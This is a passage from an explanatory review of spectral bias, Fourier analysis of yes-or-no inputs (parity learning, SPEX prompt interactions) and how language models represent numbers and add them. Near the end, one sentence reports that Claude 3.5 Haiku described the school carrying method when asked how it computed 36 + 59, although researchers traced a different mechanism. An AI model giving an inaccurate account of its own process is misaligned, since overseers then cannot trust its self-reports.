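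In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Missing the highest-frequency wave now added 100 times as much squared error as missing the lowest-frequency one, but the network still learned the lowest frequency first. When Rahaman and colleagues added random noise to a trained network's weights, the high frequencies also deteriorated first. They suggest that high frequencies require many weights to be finely tuned to one another.

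Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, saw the same order when a network with a single layer of 8,000 tanh neurons learned sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. For image classifiers, a full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel coordinates would take too much computation, so they averaged the output for each image with the outputs for similar images and treated this average as the low-frequency part. This part converged sooner than the remainder in all three networks they tested, including VGG16, a large image classifier. The method separates only two broad bands, so it can't show the order within either.

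They also compared a network with the Jacobi method, a classical way of solving equations by repeated correction. On the same physics problem, the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first. The order therefore depends on how the solver works as well as on the problem.

### The neural tangent kernel

The standard explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs x and x′ through the gradients of the network's output f:

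K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

The sum runs over all weights θ. A large value means that a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Let e(x) be the output minus the target. One small step of gradient descent on the squared error changes e(x) by −η · Σ K(x, x′) · e(x′), where η is the learning rate and the sum covers the training inputs x′.
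2. In an infinitely wide network trained with very small steps, K stays constant. It is then a fixed matrix with one row and one column per training input.
3. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of error that K only rescales, each by its eigenvalue λ. The error in each pattern shrinks independently of the others, and after t steps it is exp(−η·λ·t) times its starting value.

Patterns with small eigenvalues therefore take a long time to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) identifies these patterns by calculating the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs evenly spaced on a circle. With these inputs, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it is a circulant matrix and its eigenvectors are Fourier waves. The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², where k is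 the frequency.

The table shows how much of the original error remains if the eigenvalues follow 1/k² exactly. One unit of time is how long the error at frequency 1 takes to fall to 37% of its starting value.

| Time | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 5 | Frequency 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 47% | 89% | 97% |
| 12 | 0% | 5% | 62% | 89% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 47% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

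Based on the exact eigenvalues, frequency 10 takes 217 times as long as frequency 1 to reach the same accuracy. The 1/k² rule gives a ratio of 100 because it is less accurate at the lowest frequencies. Between frequencies 10 and 100, the rule again gives 100, and the exact ratio is 103.

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one wave at a time until 5% of the error remained. The number of epochs needed grew with the wave's frequency k, as k^1.94 in networks with one and with five hidden layers and as k^2.11 in a ten-layer network with skip connections. For inputs on the surface of a sphere, it grew roughly as k³.

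The agreement is better than the assumptions suggest, since none of these networks was infinitely wide. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) calls the regime with a constant kernel "frozen" and contrasts it with feature learning, where the kernel changes. Networks that learn modular addition develop new features, so a frozen kernel can describe at most the beginning of their training.

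Other explanations do not use the kernel. A ReLU network's output is a piecewise linear function of its input, and Rahaman and colleagues proved that the spectrum of such a function falls as a power of the frequency. The gradients also shrink as frequency rises, so updating the weights has little effect on high frequencies. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) relates the bias more generally to the smoothness of the function a network computes.

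### What changes the order

Small changes in a network's design can leave it unable to represent a low frequency. If the inputs lie on a circle and the network has no bias terms, each neuron receives a cosine of the angle. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2, which then has frequency 1, and |x|/2, which repeats twice per turn and so contains only even frequencies. Basri and colleagues proved that such a network can't represent frequency 3 or any higher odd frequency. When they trained one on 51 points from cos 3θ, it matched the points using even frequencies but was badly wrong between them, a problem that didn't occur with cos 4θ.

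The activation function also affects the bias. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, credits *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) with showing how severe the bias is for ReLU. With N fixed ReLU features, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates grows as N⁴. Some other activations reduce this ratio.

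The time needed to learn a wave of frequency k on the circle also depends on the local density of the training data. According to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020), it grows as k² divided by that density. A wave of frequency 10 should therefore take about as long to learn as one of frequency 1 where the data is 100 times sparser. In one example, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave where data was sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave where data was dense. Stopping training early to avoid fitting noise would therefore work less well in the dense region. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias toward low frequencies persists under uneven sampling.

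Rahaman and colleagues changed the shape of the data instead. They placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with L petals, and asked the network to fit waves along the curve with frequencies up to 200. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies more easily. The distance from the centre at position z on the curve is

R(z) = 1 + ½·sin(2πLz)

so the wave with L cycles along the curve is simply 2(R − 1). It varies rapidly along the curve but slowly across the plane, and the network receives positions in the plane.

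Tancik and colleagues used this dependence on the inputs to their advantage. A network that receives a pixel's coordinates and predicts its colour tends to produce a blurry image, because it barely learns the high frequencies. They replaced each coordinate v with cos(2πbv) and sin(2πbv) for a range of frequencies b, known as Fourier features. Since

cos(2πbv)·cos(2πbv′) + sin(2πbv)·sin(2πbv′) = cos(2πb(v − v′))

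the kernel now depends only on the distance between two inputs, and the choice of b and of the waves' amplitudes determines how quickly its eigenvalues fall. The images became sharp. In a smaller test with 32 training points, giving more weight to high frequencies always sped up the fit to the training data. On unseen points, however, an intermediate setting did best, because too much high-frequency content led to overfitting.

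### When low frequencies do not come first

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teach spectral bias as an established property of networks, but recent research adds conditions. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, calls it a tendency rather than a rule, because a high-frequency error can shrink faster than a low-frequency one if it starts out much larger. Suppose the high-frequency error is 200 times as large but has a hundredth of the learning rate. It then falls by twice as much per step, but still takes 100 times as long to reach 5% of its starting value. The exception therefore applies only to absolute error. Zhai's derivation is also doubtful in one respect, since it gives bias-free ReLU neurons nonzero coefficients at the odd frequencies that Basri and colleagues proved to be absent.

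Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, studied models that add up fixed functions and train only the coefficients. They proved that these models learn the lower of two frequencies first under certain conditions, but not always. They also distinguished two reasons why a frequency may be weak partway through training: the model may be learning it slowly, or may be unable to represent it. A network without bias terms, for example, cannot represent frequency 3. An analyst who saw only the output's spectrum could mistake this for slow learning.

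Dolean reported the clearest reversal, using a network that multiplies each ReLU feature by a weight that confines it to a short stretch of the input. For ordinary regression, this design reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size. But it learned high frequencies first when trained with a loss based on the function's slope, which some methods for solving differential equations use. A wave's slope grows with its frequency, so this loss gives more weight to errors at high frequencies. The order therefore depends on the loss as well as on the network and the data.

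### Inputs without an order

The inputs in all of these experiments have a natural notion of distance. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods* that closeness is not always clear for discrete data, and that the Fourier transform has to suit the structure of the data. The one-hot tokens used for modular addition are an extreme case, because every pair of different tokens is the same distance apart.

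The kernel makes the consequence precise. Take a fully connected network that receives one token. When all inputs have the same length, its kernel depends only on their inner products, which are 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. K therefore has one value, A, along the diagonal and another, B, everywhere else. The entries of any wave except the constant one add up to zero, so the other entries add up to minus the entry v(i) at position i. Multiplying K by the wave gives

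A·v(i) − B·v(i) = (A − B)·v(i)

Every frequency has the same eigenvalue, A − B, so the network learns them all at the same rate. If the numbers were evenly spaced points on a circle instead, frequency 10 would take 217 times as long to learn as frequency 1.

With two tokens side by side, two input pairs can match in both positions, one or neither, so the kernel has three values. Waves in a or b alone can now have a different eigenvalue from products of a wave in a and a wave in b. But all such products share one eigenvalue, whatever their frequencies, and the addition table consists only of these products and a constant. A table of random answers also consists mostly of products, so the kernel gives the addition rule little advantage over memorization. This may be part of why spectral bias doesn't prevent grokking networks from memorizing first.

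A frozen kernel also cannot generalize well here. For a pair (a, b) missing from the training data, it predicts each logit by adding a term that depends only on a to one that depends only on b, so it lacks the products of the two inputs' features that the clock algorithm needs. This is consistent with *Emergence in non-neural models*, where a kernel machine's test accuracy stayed near zero until its features had changed.

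A second argument does not rely on a frozen kernel. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps the addition table correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a wave with frequency 2 under the old labels has frequency 1 under the new ones. Random initial weights and randomly chosen training pairs are equally likely under either labelling, so networks must be as likely to use frequency 2 as frequency 1. Multiplying by other numbers extends this to all 56 frequencies. When the modulus is not prime, the argument applies only among frequencies that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus, so it doesn't rule out the preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found with modulus 66.

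The trained networks are consistent with this, although none of the spectral bias studies described here used one-hot inputs. The three transformers and the recurrent network whose key frequencies for addition modulo 113 appear above have 18 key frequencies in total, seven between 1 and 28 and eleven between 29 and 56. The sample is small, but it shows no preference for low frequencies. The frequencies compete, and the random initialization largely determines which ones survive.

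An order does emerge once training has placed the numbers on circles. The sines and cosines in the embedding are Fourier features with learned frequencies. For later layers, one cycle around such a circle is probably a low frequency, even if it is frequency 52 in the usual numbering.

### What the bias can predict

When the distance between inputs is meaningful, spectral bias can help predict what a network will compute at a given stage of training. Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. With high-frequency noise, the network fitted the true labels first, and its error on clean validation data was lowest at that point, before it had fitted the noise. With low-frequency noise, it learned the labels and the noise together.

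The bias can also indicate which function a network will learn when many fit the data. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find correlation functions, which physicists use to describe how fluctuations at different points in a system are related. They supplied a symmetry equation, the function's behaviour near one end and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the networks came within a few percent of the correct one in each case. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the unusual smoothness of the correct functions. ReLU networks, whose outputs have creases, did worse than networks with tanh or GELU activations.

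In a few of these cases, a sum of polynomials with a penalty on the rapidly varying terms also worked well. It has no neurons or layers, so knowing that a network arrives at the smooth answer reveals little about how it does so. Similarly, the kernel adds up the effects of all the weights, so it can predict how the output will change without identifying what any neuron does. A reverse engineer can use spectral bias to decide when in training to look for a component of the output, and what to expect between the training points. Working out how the network computes that output still requires examining the weights and intervening on them.

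## Fourier analysis of yes-or-no inputs

Much of what a language model responds to, such as whether a word is in the prompt, has no natural order or cycle. The Walsh-Hadamard transform is a version of the Fourier transform for inputs with only two possible values. It applies to any function of such inputs and doesn't require anything to be periodic.

### Functions as sums of parities

Each input is either +1 or −1. The parity of a set of inputs is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ parities, one for each set, including the empty set, whose parity is always 1. According to a standard theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), every function of these inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. Sets of inputs take the place of frequencies, and the coefficient of each parity is the average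 of the function times that parity over all 2ⁿ combinations of input values.

Take the majority of three inputs. It agrees with x₁ on six of the eight possible inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only when all three inputs are equal, which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −½. Each product of two inputs agrees with it half of the time and drops out. The result is

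majority = ½ · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

The degree of a function is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, which is 3 for the majority of three. A function's sensitivity at a particular setting of its inputs is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. For the majority of three, this is 0 when all inputs agree and 2 otherwise, so the average sensitivity over all eight settings is 1.5.

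*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses an identity that relates average sensitivity to the Fourier coefficients. Average sensitivity equals the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the size of its set. For the majority, this gives 3 · ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5 again. A small change in the input easily flips a large parity, so large parities behave like high frequencies.

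| Function of n inputs (n odd) | Degree | Average sensitivity | With n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | n | About 0.8·√n | 8 |
| Parity of all inputs | n | n | 101 |

### Hidden progress in learning parities

Networks usually fit the small parities in a function before the large ones, much as they fit slow waves first on continuous inputs. Hahn and Rofin also cite experiments by Abbe and colleagues in which networks trained on only some of the inputs tended to fill in the rest with a low-degree function.

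A single large parity has no smaller parts to learn first. Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this case in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They drew n random inputs and used the product of k of them, the relevant inputs, as the label. Any other parity matches the label exactly half the time, so a guess that includes all but one of the relevant inputs scores no better than a guess that includes none. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of relevant inputs.

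Networks learned these parities anyway. Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations, including single neurons and ordinary ReLU networks, with up to 30 inputs and k up to 4. At the best learning rate, each configuration solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped.

This could look like a lucky random search, but in a million runs none succeeded early, as some random searches would. The explanation lies in the first gradient. Consider one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with a loss that rewards agreement with the label y. The size of the average gradient for weight i is the average of

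y · xᵢ · step(x₁ + … + xₙ)

where the step function is 1 if the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If xᵢ is relevant, it cancels out of the product y because xᵢ² = 1, leaving a parity of k − 1 inputs. If it is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 inputs. The gradients are therefore Fourier coefficients of the step function, which is a shifted and halved majority. With five inputs and k = 2, they have size 0.19 for the relevant weights and 0.06 for the others.

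Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n grows, so a learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from noise, but it moves the weights in a useful direction from the start. During the plateau in accuracy, the largest change in any weight since initialization grew steadily. Unlike the restricted loss for modular addition, this measure does not require knowing the finished solution.

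The convergence proof for ReLU networks requires a special initialization and very large batches, but the experiments succeeded without either. The networks also grokked when the training set was limited.

### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin studied the parity of all n inputs, which is hard for transformers to learn and which they rarely extend to longer inputs. Older recurrent networks learn it easily. Transformers can represent parity in principle, so Hahn and Rofin looked at how small changes to the weights affect the output.

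Attention averages over n positions, so flipping one input typically changes the average by only about 1/n. Layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can amplify this small difference. To compute parity, either the weights or the amplification must grow with n, and at high amplification a slight change in the weights ruins the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that when inputs are long and outputs are ±1, a tiny random change in the weights causes a mean squared change in the output of at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by n. This bound is close to 1 for parity but approaches 0 for majority as n grows.

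They tested the prediction on transformers trained to compute functions of 4 to 30 inputs. For parity, the solutions became more fragile as the number of inputs grew. For three other functions (the majority, the first input and the mean), fragility was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. In another test, they trained transformers on part of the table for a random function of ten inputs. The functions the transformers inferred for the whole table were less sensitive than the originals.

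Writing out intermediate results removes the problem. If the model outputs the parity of the first input, then the parity of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new input. These solutions remained robust with around 300 inputs. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and does not directly describe how training proceeds.

Later work has sharpened the distinction between what transformers can represent and what they learn:

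- Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, because its average sensitivity grows little faster than √n. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that does, with standard softmax attention and no layer normalization.
- Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived a bound on the error on unseen inputs. For parity, it grows linearly with input length if the model writes out its steps and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound assumes that training finds a solution with weights no larger, and no more fragile, than those of a network they designed by hand.
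- *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute parity on long enough inputs, even the parity of a few fixed inputs. But the same holds for returning the first input, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths, so the result is a poor guide to practical difficulty.

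### Finding large coefficients with queries

The spectrum of a trained model is also hard to compute because it has so many coefficients. Twenty inputs give 1,048,576, and a prompt of 1,000 words gives about 10³⁰¹. Without further structure, computing them all requires running the model on every possible input.

Goldreich and Levin (1989), working on cryptography, showed how to find only the large coefficients if the algorithm can choose which inputs to query. Kushilevitz and Mansour (1991) used such a search to learn decision trees. The search groups the parities by whether they contain x₁, then splits each group by whether they contain x₂, and so on, discarding any group whose squared coefficients sum to less than a threshold.

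The total for a group can be estimated without knowing its members. After j splits, all parities in a group contain the same subset of the first j inputs. Each sample consists of one random setting z for the remaining inputs and two random settings, y and y′, for the first j. The average over many samples of the product of f(y, z), f(y′, z), and the parity of the shared subset at y and at y′ estimates the group's total.

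When the outputs are ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1. If the function is the majority of three unknown inputs out of 20, its nonzero coefficients have size ½ and their squares are ¼, so at most four groups can reach a total of ¼ at any stage. Splitting them gives at most eight new groups at each of the 20 stages, so the search takes no more than 160 estimates.

A single hidden parity is hard to learn from random examples, but it takes only n + 1 queries if we can choose the inputs. We query one starting input, then flip each of its n bits in turn to see whether the output changes.

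### SPEX and the words of a prompt

A language model can be queried in this way by masking parts of a prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) treats each word, sentence or image patch as an input that is either present or masked. The function's value is a number from the model's output, such as the logit for "positive" when the model classifies a film review, or how likely the model is to produce its original answer.

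One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the score is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 when only one is present. This function is exactly the parity of the two words. Each word on its own has a coefficient of 0, so a method that scores words separately would miss the double negative.

SPEX assumes that only a few such interactions are large. It finds them in three steps:

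1. Run the model on 256 related masks and transform the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which combines many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain at most one large one.
2. Repeat with a fixed set of words switched in every mask. This reverses a coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of the words in that interaction. The signs across many such sets identify the words, and an error-correcting code makes the identification robust to noise.
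3. Subtract the interactions found so far, and search the remainder.

The procedure uses three separate collections of masks. It takes about 39,000 samples for a prompt of 467 to 973 words and about 16,000 for one of 8 to 11 words. A prompt of 8 to 11 words has fewer than 16,000 possible masks, so the procedure needs fewer samples than testing every mask only when the prompt is longer.

Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two question-answering tasks. DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. The table gives the variance explained on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The last column shows the better result from two methods that score each input separately, LIME and Banzhaf values.

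| Task | Number of inputs | SPEX | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter, but on long prompts the recovered ones leave a quarter to a half of the variance unexplained. On prompts short enough for older methods to enumerate every interaction up to a given size, those methods often did about as well.

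SPEX can also help debug models. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version.

### ProxySPEX and its successors

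Three months later, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold at equal accuracy. They noticed that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. For a set of three words, this means most of the pairs within it. In tests on film reviews and image captions, the pattern held for more than 80% of the subsets that leave out one input.

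Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one input at a time. ProxySPEX fits a sum of many small trees to the model's outputs on random masks, then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. On prompts of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX explained the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear method without interactions.

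Because of this shortcut, the trees performed poorly in simulations where interactions of five inputs had no smaller ones leading up to them. Networks have the same difficulty with a hidden parity. ProxySPEX could therefore miss an interaction that SPEX might find, since SPEX doesn't rely on smaller ones.

Two studies support the sparsity assumption. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled the interactions from 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset and found that nearly all were close to zero. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output on every masked version of a prompt. Testing every masked version is feasible only with few inputs, so this result provides little evidence about long prompts.

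Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are more critical, even though Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX. They note that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret and that the tests cover only a handful of datasets. The human labels for HotpotQA mark which sentences are relevant but not how they combine, so researchers can't use the labels to confirm an interaction. No one has shown that acting on the results improves a model's reasoning.

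### From interactions to mechanisms

Fourier analysis of yes-or-no inputs is the most direct extension of Fourier analysis to behaviour without periodic structure, and it works on models whose weights are secret. But the coefficients only describe the function a model computes, so they don't identify the algorithm the model uses to compute it.

The sparsity of a function's spectrum does not determine how simple an algorithm for computing it is. A program can find the majority of 101 inputs by counting, yet the majority function has 2¹⁰⁰ nonzero coefficients, while the parity of the same inputs has only one.

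The description is also limited to a single prompt, and to unusual versions of it. Random masks remove about half of the words, so nearly all test inputs for a 1,000-word review lack between 450 and 550 words. A good fit on these inputs doesn't guarantee a good fit when someone changes one word of the intact review.

Butler and colleagues studied the mechanism more directly by masking parts of the model instead of the prompt. They treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the inputs, switched off random subsets 5,000 times, and recorded accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used the resulting interactions to choose which heads to remove, and the reduced model answered new questions better than one chosen with LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers. This method can find heads that jointly affect accuracy, but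 it doesn't show what those heads compute.

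## Numbers, weekdays and addition in pretrained language models

Several research teams have found that many language models trained on ordinary text store numbers as waves. There is no obvious reason for them to do so, since ordinary addition has no wraparound and their training text contains no addition tables modulo 113. Most of the evidence comes from open models with up to 8 billion parameters, in which a number such as 108 is usually a single token.

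### Approximate size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

The Fourier transform of the model's number embeddings had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar peaks. To trace these periodic components through the model, the researchers converted each layer's output directly into scores for the number tokens and took the Fourier transform of those scores, which had peaks at roughly the same periods. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while the attention output in layer 40 was strongest at periods 5 and 10.

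These short waves can't distinguish 108 from 118, because both end in 8. Longer waves give the number's approximate size. An estimate off by less than 5 is enough, because 108 is then the closest number that ends in 8.

Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour with filters. They classed waves with periods longer than about 10 as low-frequency and the rest as high-frequency, then removed one group at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

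| Filtered components | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When low frequencies were removed from the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When high frequencies were removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines the remainders. But the last row shows that removing high frequencies from the MLPs as well as attention cut accuracy to 27%, from 78% with attention alone filtered. The MLPs evidently help compute remainders too, and can partly compensate when attention lacks high frequencies.

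The waves come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch had no such peaks and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs with frozen embeddings from a pretrained model. That experiment reused the whole embedding, so it doesn't prove that the waves alone made the difference.

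### Digits on circles, numbers on a helix

When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers and gets the sum wrong, the error is usually a multiple of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that a model that stored numbers by size alone would more often be off by 1 or 2. They looked instead for a separate circular representation of each digit.

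A separate linear probe for each digit maps the model's internal vector to a point on a circle with ten positions. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the rest. They recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%. Using a single circle to represent the whole number gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

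Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it modulo 10, so moving the 7 in 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva made this edit in Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the answers were close. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but most edits don't produce the intended number, so the model probably also stores the number in some other form or passes it on before the edited layer.

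For the last digit, this circle is a wave with period 10. The circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of a wave with period 100. Its angle stays fixed for ten numbers and then jumps, while the wave's angle changes steadily. The two angles never differ by more than about 32°, so a probe for one will partly detect the other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the smooth version. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. Besides peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, they found a direction along which the vectors for these numbers grow roughly in proportion to the number. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of a itself and

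cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle that also advances along a line is a helix, and they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

To test their formula, they used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector during a model's run on one input with a vector for another input. If the new vector holds the information the model uses, the answer should change to match. They inserted the vector predicted by their formula and measured how much the logit of the matching answer rose. The table gives the largest effect in any layer of GPT-J.

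| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the real vector's effect and does better than an equal number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the helix doesn't succeed just because its formula can fit anything. For division, the helix does no better than a polynomial, which suggests that the vectors have structure the helix doesn't capture.

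Kantamneni and Tegmark then propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. Patching supports this order. It also identifies about 1% of the neurons, which are enough to answer 80% of the questions. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves and linear terms preserves roughly three quarters of their performance.

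The evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is much better than the evidence that they add them with the clock algorithm, and the weak point is again the multiplication step. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs produce the helix for a + b, and they only suppose that a trigonometric identity is involved. A model that averaged points, as in the pizza algorithm, could end up with the same helix, and so could any model that adds correctly and stores the sum in the same format as its inputs.

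### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined some of the same models and concluded that the models have no coherent algorithm for arithmetic. The study covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, and used only questions that each model answered correctly.

Patching identified the components that matter in Llama 3 8B. When all the others were replaced with their average activations, the remaining circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. In the MLPs of the later layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough.

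They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two inputs. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to inputs in a particular range, or to inputs that leave a particular remainder when divided by some number. An automated procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

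Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29% on questions where the rule applies, and by less on other questions. Each answer depends on several rules, so the others can often make up for a missing one. The questions answered wrongly had slightly more rules, not fewer as Nikankin and colleagues had expected, but the neurons together contributed less to the right answer.

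This finding is partly compatible with the helix, because a neuron that responds to every fifth number is periodic, and one that responds to a broad range can be built from low frequencies. Nikankin and colleagues accept the waves as part of the mechanism but call the Fourier account incomplete. The disagreement is over whether the neurons form a coordinated calculation or a loose collection of rules whose combined effects happen to produce the right answer. Classifying neurons one at a time can't settle this, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories came from their own inspection.

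### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that doesn't assume waves. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from features of which only a few are active at a time, and followed how those features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | Features for the inputs | Combination | Result |
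|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Near 36; near 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | A stored fact about 6 + 9 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum, which neither path would produce alone.

Interventions support the separation between the two paths. Suppressing the features for approximate inputs weakened the approximate path but left the last-digit path unchanged. Suppressing the feature for 6 + 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. The same feature was active in a citation where the model had to work out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer was 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

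Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying a 1, which isn't what the researchers had traced.

The two paths resemble the low and high frequencies in GPT-2-XL. A feature for "ends in 5" repeats with period 10, and a feature for "near 92" varies slowly. But the combining step differs from the clock, because it uses a stored table of digit pairs instead of a trigonometric identity. The method is biased towards this description, since it forces the substitute to use few features at a time and might split one smooth calculation into many separate facts. The researchers also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which a few waves cannot describe. The largest version of the substitute has a reconstruction error of about 22%.

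### Circles for weekdays and months

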